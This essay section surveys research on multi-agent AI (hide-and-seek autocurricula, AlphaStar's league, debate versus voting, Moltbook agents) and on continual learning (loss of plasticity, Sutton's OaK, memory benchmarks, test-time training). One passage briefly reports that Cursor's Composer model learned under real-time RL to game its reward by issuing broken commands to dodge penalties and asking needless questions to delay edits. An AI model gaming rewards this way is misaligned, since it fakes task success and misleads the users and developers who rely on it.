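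## Whether interacting agents achieve more than one agent alone

Competing agents can set one another ever harder challenges. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term autocurriculum for this. To show what is missing without opponents, the paper describes a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player tries to do the same with white stones, the game becomes roughly Go, which people have studied for more than 2,000 years.

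### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. The hiders scored 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

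The two teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter. A quirk of the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on.
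6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building.

At each stage, one team's new strategy created a problem for the other. The seekers, for example, had no use for ramps until the hiders had shelters. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes often when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. So a person had to choose what the reward should depend on, whereas the competing agents learned what mattered by playing against their opponents.

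But the skills the agents learned were of limited use in other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, and on three of them they did slightly better than curious agents or agents with no earlier training. They were slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than untrained agents did, even though they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think that the network had mixed its skills in a way that made them hard to reuse. They also accept that this game probably has no seventh stage.

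### Why two-sided contests run out of novelty

Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) suggests picturing all the strategies for such a game arranged in the shape of a spinning top. A strategy's height represents its strength. The width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many different styles, and narrows toward the highest skill. The researchers found this shape in nine real games.

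A two-player zero-sum game has a best way to play that no opponent can exploit, so new ideas gain less as both players approach it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every time, and neither has any reason to try something else. In a game as large as Go, a program can improve for a very long time before this matters. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think agents need interactions outside two-player zero-sum games for innovations to keep building on one another.

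Agents can also stop improving long before they play as well as they could. Suppose an agent learns rock, paper, scissors by playing only against its latest version. If that version always plays rock, the agent learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each change beats the previous version, but the agent never becomes a better player. If it instead plays against all its earlier versions equally often, no single move beats them on average, and the way to avoid being exploited is to mix all three.

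*StarCraft II* has many such circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind dealt with them by training AlphaStar in a league of twelve learning agents:

- **Three main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and all past players, and most often against the players that beat them.
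- **Three main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **Six league exploiters** looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

DeepMind restarted the exploiters from time to time so that they would find new weaknesses. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 different players. The main agents finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for agents that had only imitated human games. The newest players mostly dominated the older ones, which suggests that the league wasn't just cycling through the same strategies.

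The league shows how much an agent can gain from well-chosen opponents. However, the opponents didn't supply all the variety, because DeepMind chose who played whom and sometimes rewarded agents during training for following strategies taken from human games.

### Arguments inside one model

Agents might also help one another by arguing, and some researchers think a single language model can benefit similarly by arguing with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares how six models reasoned about 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. The other four had learned only to follow instructions.

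The researchers had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reasoning and count four "conversational behaviours":

- asking a question and then answering it;
- shifting to a different idea or approach;
- disagreeing with an earlier idea, as in "Wait, that can't be right";
- reconciling conflicting ideas.

DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. These figures account for R1's longer output. The judge also tried to identify separate voices in the reasoning, and in one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

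To test whether such behaviour helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues altered the activity inside a model while it worked. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features. One feature was active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The researchers strengthened it in a smaller model that had learned from R1's answers, and had that model play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as follows:

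$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32.$$

On 1,024 of these puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made all four conversational behaviours more common and led the model to compare its result with the target about six more times per puzzle.

In another experiment, the researchers used RL to train a small base model on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Its output also contained more self-questioning and disagreement, although neither was rewarded. The researchers then trained some copies of the model on dialogues between several characters and others on monologues, with correct answers to the same problems in both sets, before applying RL. After 40 steps of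 RL, the dialogue version scored about 38% and the monologue version 28%. The gap was larger in a small Llama model, where the dialogue version scored 40% and the monologue version 18% after 150 steps. But the first model eventually matched its dialogue version without training on either set, so in that case the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

### Social reasoning or self-checking

These experiments give fairly good evidence that this way of writing helps small models play Countdown, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is social. Someone solving a puzzle alone might well write "Wait, that can't be right", and the judge would count it as a conflict of perspectives.

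Kim, Lai and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of a human rater. Agreement on the four behaviours ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people and models can apply the definitions similarly, but not that the definitions pick out anything social. The researchers also tested how well the judge could tell voices apart by giving it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. With two speakers, it assigned 82% of the words to the right person. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show whether the judge would also find several voices in one person's writing.

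The steering results also fit a simpler explanation, that the surprise feature just makes the model stop and reconsider. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something particular to the surprise feature. Suppressing that feature made all four conversational behaviours rarer but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model's usual performance doesn't seem to have depended much on those behaviours.

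The comparison between dialogues and monologues has a similar problem. Characters in a dialogue question and correct one another, while the researchers' example monologue goes straight through the problem. The dialogues therefore probably contained more checking as well as more voices. Researchers could train a third group of models on monologues with as many doubts, checks and changes of approach as the dialogues. If the models trained on dialogues still did better, that would show that the separate voices matter.

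All the experiments that changed a model's behaviour used models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, the only evidence is a correlation between conversational behaviour and accuracy.

Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one. The distinction might not have mattered to Vygotsky, who thought that private reasoning begins as conversation. In either case, one network generates all the voices, so none of them has information that the others lack. Evans and colleagues cite these experiments to support their view that intelligence is plural, but two of the three researchers also worked on the experiments.

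### Debate and voting

Separate agents can combine their answers without any discussion, by voting. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five such agents the vote is right about 68% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. Debate takes more work than a vote, so it is worth having only if it is more accurate.

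Copies of the same model may gain much less from voting, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among three copies raises accuracy to 97.2% on the half the model usually gets right but lowers it to 21.6% on the half it usually gets wrong, so the average falls slightly to 59.4%.

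In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Five copies of a model each answered a question. In the debates, they then read one another's answers and could change their own, for up to five rounds, before a final vote. The table gives the average scores when every agent could see all the others' answers.

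| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

In arithmetic, voting raised the Qwen model's score from 81% to 99%, while five rounds of debate lowered it to 67%. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, such as the medical questions with Qwen, but voting required less computing because each agent answered only once. Richardson and colleagues cite other studies that gave both methods the same amount of computing, in which debate didn't reliably outperform one model that answered several times and took its most common answer.

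### Why debate can leave agents no wiser

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. An agent's urn contains three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Each time it sees another agent's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If the other agents have the same beliefs, the new ball is white 60% of the time. The expected share of white balls is then

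$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.6,$$

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but playing longer doesn't make winning more likely than losing. Similarly, a debate may convince an agent of the right answer or the wrong one, but on average it doesn't make the agent more accurate.

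Debate makes the agents more alike, which can reduce the benefit of voting. If the three agents from the earlier example debated until they all agreed, and each was still right 60% of the time, their unanimous answer would be right 60% of the time. A majority vote before the debate would have been right 64.8% of the time.

The theorem applies when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. It also counts every answer equally, whatever reasons the agent gives for it. That leaves out what people mainly hope for from debate, that a good argument will convince those who are wrong. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the agents' average accuracy in the experiments stayed almost flat from round to round, so they don't seem to have been good at recognising better arguments.

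Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any agent that gave the correct answer had to keep it. The Qwen agents then averaged 82.9% after five rounds, well above the result of a simple vote. The researchers could do this only because they knew the correct answers, but the method would be practical for tasks where a program can check answers. When the agents used the majority's answer as a guide instead, they did better than in an ordinary debate but slightly worse on average than a simple vote.

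Differences between the studies may explain why a model can benefit from arguing with itself but not with its copies. Kim, Lai and colleagues compared dialogues with monologues, not with votes. They also rewarded their models for correct answers, so training could strengthen the kinds of objection that led to those answers. Choi's agents hadn't learned from the results of their debates, and training them to argue might change the outcome.

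### Different knowledge and divided work

Groups gain more when their members make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 90% of questions right in two subjects and none in a third, and the third subject is different for each model. Each model alone averages 60%. In every subject, a majority vote is right if the two competent models are both right, which happens 81% of the time. A vote among three copies of one model would average only about 65%.

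Telling copies of a model to play different roles doesn't necessarily give them different knowledge. Choi and colleagues told agents to answer as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. On medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On school mathematics problems, with a similar mix of roles, the best debate scored 89.0% and the vote 93.7%.

Agents can also divide up the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and ways of organising agents. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. In some teams the agents worked separately, in others they talked directly to one another, in others a coordinator assigned and checked the work, and in the rest the agents had a coordinator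 and also talked directly.

| Task | Change compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Analysing financial information, with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Searching the web, with agents talking directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, with any kind of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would take an agent from 30% to about 54%. Financial analysis splits easily into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on earlier ones, so agents that have only part of the information interfere with one another. They also have to use some of their computing on messages, which leave out much of what the sender knows.

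Teams generally did worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that holds more widely, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people may then give them harder ones. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers' formula explained about 37% of the variation in performance. The formula was more useful for choosing how to organise the agents, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases set aside for testing.

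Checking also helped. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, which could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. Zhuang's society of models also did worse without its checking step.

A team of agents can look better than it is when it uses more computing than the single agent it is compared with. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of its models beat a single one by about 90% on the company's own test of research tasks. It also reported that teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. A customer who wants a thorough answer quickly may still prefer the team, because several agents can search at once.

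*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams of agents that write software, notes that earlier researchers attributed the limits of larger teams to duplicated work, limited diversity and the growing effort of coordination. If every agent must communicate with every other, three agents need 3 connections and ten need 45.

### Moltbook

In these experiments, a handful of agents worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. Moltbook, a social network that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, has far more AI agents. They post, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that stores an agent's memory and personality in text files and activates the agent on a schedule. The agent's owner can write these files, and the agent can edit them.

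It is hard to tell how much of Moltbook's content people made. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studied the 290,251 posts in a public dataset covering the first twelve days and identified three agents whose activity showed signs of automation that, in her view, rule out a person controlling them. She also found agents adapting the chains of transmission from Islamic scholarship, which record who passed on a saying, to check whether software was safe. Three agents can show that some striking posts came from machines, but not what share did, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure. Even when an agent writes a post without help, its owner's instructions may strongly influence what it writes.

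Studies disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts drifted away from their declared personalities. They adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others did not follow them. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, although agents usually withdrew before a quarrel became serious.

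*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) used a stricter test. It looked for changes in agents' behaviour that came from sustained interaction and that ordinary drift or outside events couldn't explain, and found no robust sign of them. The two results are compatible. A language model that reads an angry discussion tends to continue in the same tone, so one agent can affect another's next reply without changing how that other agent behaves the following week.

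*Form Without Function* (2026) found even less social life. Agents rarely returned one another's attention and hardly ever argued, and their votes were a poor guide to the quality of posts. When strict rules in the agents' instructions changed, behaviour across the site changed overnight, while agents mostly ignored gentler guidance. A change in how much agents post could therefore look like a social trend when it came from new instructions. Other traits, such as flattery and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same whatever the instructions, so the study attributes them to the underlying models.

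The study limits its conclusion to agents without real goals, lasting memory or social motives, and populations that have these might behave differently. Moltbook also gave its agents no common task, so it can't show whether a large population solves problems that one agent can't. Its agents could keep posting while ignoring almost everyone, whereas agents in hide-and-seek lost if they ignored their opponents.

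## Whether a system must go on learning from its own experience

The language models behind the agents on Moltbook, like most in use, had been trained on an enormous record of what people have learned. That training had ended, so nothing an agent read or did on Moltbook changed its model's weights while it was posting. Some researchers think such a system can't be fully intelligent because, in their view, intelligence consists of working things out for oneself. Others have the more practical worry that it will fail at jobs that require knowledge no record contains.

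### Intelligence as a process

Richardson and colleagues argue that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. A solver tries something, meets resistance from the material or from other people, changes its view of the problem if it has to, and tries again. They see the same cycle in honeybees choosing a nest site. Scouts dance to advertise rival sites and signal each other to stop dancing, and the swarm commits to a site only as evidence builds up.

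They divide this process into seven features and judge which features each of nine kinds of AI system has. The systems range from the prompting methods of 2022 to debating agents, coding agents and systems that automate research. In the table, "seem to" means that the output makes the feature appear present, but they think it is absent.

| Feature | Meaning | Judgement on the nine kinds of system |
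|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Making many attempts and using the failures | All carry it out, though reasoning models do so only on hard tasks |
| Temporal extension | Returning to the work later and building on earlier attempts | All only seem to |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerating not knowing, and noticing when a problem is badly posed | All only seem to |
| Feedback with the medium | Letting the material change the course of the work | Seven carry it out |
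| Value-laden framing | Deciding which problems and moves are worthwhile | Automated researchers seem to, the rest don't |
| Accountability in dialogue | Answering objections, and changing course when they are good | Four seem to, five don't |
| Formation | Becoming a different practitioner through the work | Three seem to, six don't |

These are the researchers' own judgements about idealised types of system. They collected no data, and some of the answers follow from their rules alone. For temporal extension and formation, a system gets credit only if the solver itself carries earlier work forward, and notes that it reads back don't count. A system with fixed weights could therefore never get credit. Agents that update their own weights might, but Richardson and colleagues left them out of the table because nobody has yet given them the right test.

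They propose testing a solver by having it work on a problem, removing its stored record, and later giving it the same problem or a related one. It passes if it avoids its earlier mistakes or tries a different approach. For people, the second session would come weeks or months after the first. The MIT researchers did something similar when they deleted the throwing trick from one agent's notes, and the agent became far slower. Its experience had helped it a great deal, but all of the benefit seems to have been stored in its notes.

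Richardson and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which a machine can match a person:

- **Weak equivalence:** it produces the same outputs.
- **Strong equivalence:** it also shows the same seven features, each carried out in its own way.
- **Hard equivalence:** it uses the same algorithm and the same basic operations.

They think hard equivalence is too strict a standard for a machine that isn't built like a brain, and that weak equivalence is too lenient. Their example of a weak match is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But its predictions often stayed accurate when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, so it probably wasn't using what the instructions meant.

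There is good evidence that people learn less from seeing answers than from working them out. In one experiment that Richardson and colleagues cite, secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI system solved more mathematics practice problems. When they lost access, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided the harm.

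It is less clear that this applies to a language model. In pretraining, a model has to guess each word before it is given the correct one, which is more like doing the exercises than reading the answers. Other people chose the words it practises on, but it still fails and revises billions of times.

### If two systems perform equally well

The opposing view is that a system that does as well as a person on new tasks is as intelligent as that person, whatever its history. Turing's conversation test and Legg and Hutter's measure both reflect this view.

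A well-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation. It would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. But nobody could build it. If a person makes 50 remarks and each could be any of 1,000 sentences, the machine needs replies for

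$$1{,}000^{50} = 10^{150}$$

conversations, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that does well on a wide range of new tasks must be doing something other than looking up answers. Centaur's trouble with altered instructions doesn't count against the performance view either, since it is a failure of performance on a different test.

Copying also makes it hard to insist that an intelligent system must have learned from its own experience. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton predicted that future robots won't each learn from scratch, because people will copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning. A new copy has done nothing yet, but it has the same weights as the original and would approach any problem in the same way. Richardson and colleagues could accept that the copy needs no past of its own, because they define intelligence as an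 activity. On their definition, the copy would be intelligent as soon as it started trying and revising, though they would still want its work to change it.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that someone can reason well without learning much from new experience. Surgeons removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still learn some skills. Over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it. With his reasoning intact, he might have passed a version of Richardson's test, but he couldn't hold a job, live alone or keep up with changes in the world after 1953.

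### A world too big to know in advance

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think every agent is in a similar position. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in.

Suppose the world holds a million facts, each place requires 100 of them, and an agent has room for 10,000. If the agent's knowledge is a fixed random selection, it will on average know one of the 100 facts it needs. If it can learn on arrival, it could know all 100. This example exaggerates the problem, because much knowledge is useful everywhere, and human text is a very good selection of it. But a model can't learn from text written before its training what a particular customer wants today or how a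 particular robot's motors have worn.

The argument shows that something in the system has to change, but that could be a page of notes, which can also hold 100 facts. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang pointed out that assistants remember things about her, Sutton replied that their weights never change, and mentioned all the new concepts that training a language model had required. He seems to mean that notes can add facts but can't give the model new ways of representing them. That may be true of a skill like flying by echolocation, Javed's example, but it's less obvious for office work, where new ideas can usually be put into words.

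### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The simplest remedy would be to leave the training on after release. Two things go wrong.

A system that goes on learning can suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and found that learning the second task ruined its performance on the first. A network with two weights shows why. Suppose question A activates both weights, so the network answers $w_1 + w_2$, and the right answer is 1. Question B activates only the first weight, and the right answer is 0. If both weights start at 0.5, the network gets A right. Training it on B alone pushes $w_1$ down to 0 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so its answer to A is now 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would have answered both questions correctly, and the network would have found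 them if it had practised A alongside B. Engineers therefore mix old examples into the new ones, or penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When they have a lot of new data, they often discard the network and train another from scratch.

The other problem is loss of plasticity, where the network gets worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated this in three settings.

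In the first, they paired 1,000 kinds of picture to make about half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures for each task and was then tested on 200 others before moving on to the next. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, although the tasks hadn't become any harder, it did about as badly as a linear network or worse. A linear network has no hidden layers.

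In the second, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept all the old pictures in its training, so forgetting couldn't explain the result. At first its earlier learning gave it an advantage over a new network trained on the same pictures. After 40 kinds this advantage began to shrink, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

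The third used RL to teach a simulated ant to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the standard method did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant's walking improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time.

Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become near duplicates. The same problem may explain why Cook's generations of agents benefited from starting with new networks. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few units at a time:

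1. Adjust the weights after each example in the usual way.
2. Update a running score for the usefulness of each hidden unit, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|.$$

3. Protect new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful.
4. Every so often, replace the least useful of the older units with one that has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

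A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect until training changes them. Replacements are rare. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, one of the last layer's 512 units was replaced about every 200 updates. Replacing units this way is trial and error among the parts of a network, because new units vary randomly and the useful ones are kept.

It worked well in all three settings. The network learning 100 kinds of picture no longer fell behind a new one, and the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving, though the researchers also added a small penalty on large weights in the ant experiment. Such a penalty alone preserved plasticity in the paired-picture tasks.

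These were small networks by current standards. Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study of large language models would be far too expensive. In a further test with handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity. The experiments also didn't show a cure for forgetting, because the researchers either kept the old pictures in training or didn't test the network on old tasks. So Sutton was making a prediction when he told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm.

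### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton has a design for an agent that would learn throughout its life, called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a talk he gave, every part of the agent learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent keeps creating new abstractions as well. A household robot whose reward depends on serving coffee would do the following, with all the steps running at once:

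1. Learn which actions bring reward, and forecast how much reward each situation will lead to.
2. Combine the features it already perceives into new ones, such as "the cup is full".
3. Rank the features by how useful they are.
4. For each of the best features, set itself the problem of bringing it about, such as getting a cup full.
5. Learn a way of behaving that solves this problem, and when to stop. Sutton calls this an option.
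6. Learn to predict where each option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
7. Plan with these predictions, so that it can think about filling a cup without considering every movement of its arm.
8. Keep track of what has proved useful, and discard the rest.

The design is attractive because the robot finds its own subproblems, whereas in most RL today people supply them. The robot can also build further features from each useful option, so in principle it could keep forming higher abstractions as long as it had the computing power.

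But every step relies on networks that can learn indefinitely. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* names forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn as the obstacles. Sutton says OaK is out of reach until deep networks can keep learning reliably.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They hope to build an agent with a trillion weights that keeps learning, and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they want it to run on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can draw 700 watts. The published results supporting these aims are mostly for parts of the design, such as continual backpropagation, and nobody seems to have demonstrated a complete OaK agent.

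### Long context and written notes

Developers can already let a model with fixed weights use its experience. The simplest way is to keep the whole history of its work in the context, the text it can see when it answers. The model keeps nothing from that experience once the history is removed. As the history grows, it takes more computation to process and eventually no longer fits in the context.

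Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much it helps a system to keep learning from its own experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may look things up as many as 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer lookups on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

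To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its experience and once starting fresh on every question. They then calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}.$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows average gains over the six tasks for two models from early 2026.

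| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The history, with summaries when it gets long (the coding agents Claude Code and Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Memories that a program called Mem0 extracts and retrieves | not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook that a program called ACE updates after each problem | not tested | 8.6% |

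So models with fixed weights do improve with experience, but they missed most of the possible improvement. The best system gained almost nothing on three of the six tasks. Asawa and colleagues say that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. It did in most of their comparisons, but Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. GPT-5.4 with its whole history did well by learning within each version of a task, but it carried over almost nothing when the version changed.

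Written notes last longer than a context, and people can inspect and correct them. But the model has to write them before it is clear what information will be useful later, and it may save a false rule along with the true ones.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on longer sequences. It has 120 five-level tasks from 89 professional roles. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes a chip needs, and later levels use that list to repair the chip and write to its customers. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next and can keep its notes between tasks. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

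These scores, which seem low, are weak evidence about whether the systems learned. A system that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks. Later levels are harder, so a system could be learning even if its pass rate stayed steady. The marking is also strict, because an agent must meet all of a level's criteria, about 27 on average. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time, independently, would still fail about a quarter of the levels. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything afterwards. To isolate the benefit of experience, the researchers would need to run the same systems with their notes erased between levels.

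### Changing the weights during use

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it works, so what it learns could in principle outlast both the context and the notes. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 papers on this and related methods. Most of the evidence showed models getting better at predicting the text they were reading or at the kind of task they were practising. This is real adaptation, but it doesn't show that an assistant would remember next week that a user is allergic to nuts.

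The researchers also updated three sizes of the language model Qwen3 once on each invented fact. The update made the right answer more probable, but the models never recalled a fact when asked about it in an open question. If an update raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 5%, for example, the usual measure of error improves greatly, from 6.9 to 3.0, but the model will still nearly always say something else.

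A single update is a weak form of training. More updates might have made the model retain the facts, but they could also have damaged something else. Test-time training already works better when a program can score many attempts at the same problem. A user who mentions an allergy once gives the model much less to learn from.

Frequent retraining avoids this shortage by pooling what many users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects signals from people's sessions with its Composer model and trains the model on them. Cursor reports in *Real-time RL for Composer* that this can produce a new version every five hours. The changes persist in the weights, and every user gets them. In the company's own comparisons, summarised in daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

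That is a small improvement, but it comes from real use, and it could add up if each round brought a little more. The model also learned to cheat, sometimes issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty or asking needless questions to put off an edit. The company learns here as much as the model does, since Cursor's engineers decide what counts as a good session and run the training separately. A customer with unusual needs has very little influence on the result.

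### A year in a new job

Richardson's test can't settle whether any of this matters, because a model with fixed weights will fail it once its notes are gone, however well it works with them. A better experiment would place three copies of one model in a company whose software, customers and rules all date from after the model's training. They would do the same work for a year with the same amount of computing power:

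- The first would keep its weights fixed but could use notes and a long context.
- The second would have the same aids and also update its weights as it worked.
- The third would have fixed weights and no experience of the job. Before each monthly test, it would receive the second copy's current weights and notes.

The monthly tests would use problems that none of them had seen, including some that required ideas nobody had written down. Existing benchmarks contain parts of this design. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, has agents do 100 related subtasks in order and compares the results with doing each one separately. But a year's work would be a much longer sequence, and the method the second copy would need for updating its weights doesn't yet work reliably.

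If the first copy performed as well as the second all year, a system would not need to keep learning in its weights after release, at least for this kind of work. If the second copy's lead grew each month, and was largest on problems that the notes didn't help with, lasting changes to the weights would be necessary. The third copy would show whether those changes had to come from the system's own experience. If it did as well as the second, some system would have to keep learning, but the others could copy it.

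## Whether what is learned amounts to one general ability

A model trained for a year on one job might become very good at it and no better at anything else. If all its abilities depend on one general ability, practice that improves it should help with every task. Developers will have to work on each ability individually if they are separate.

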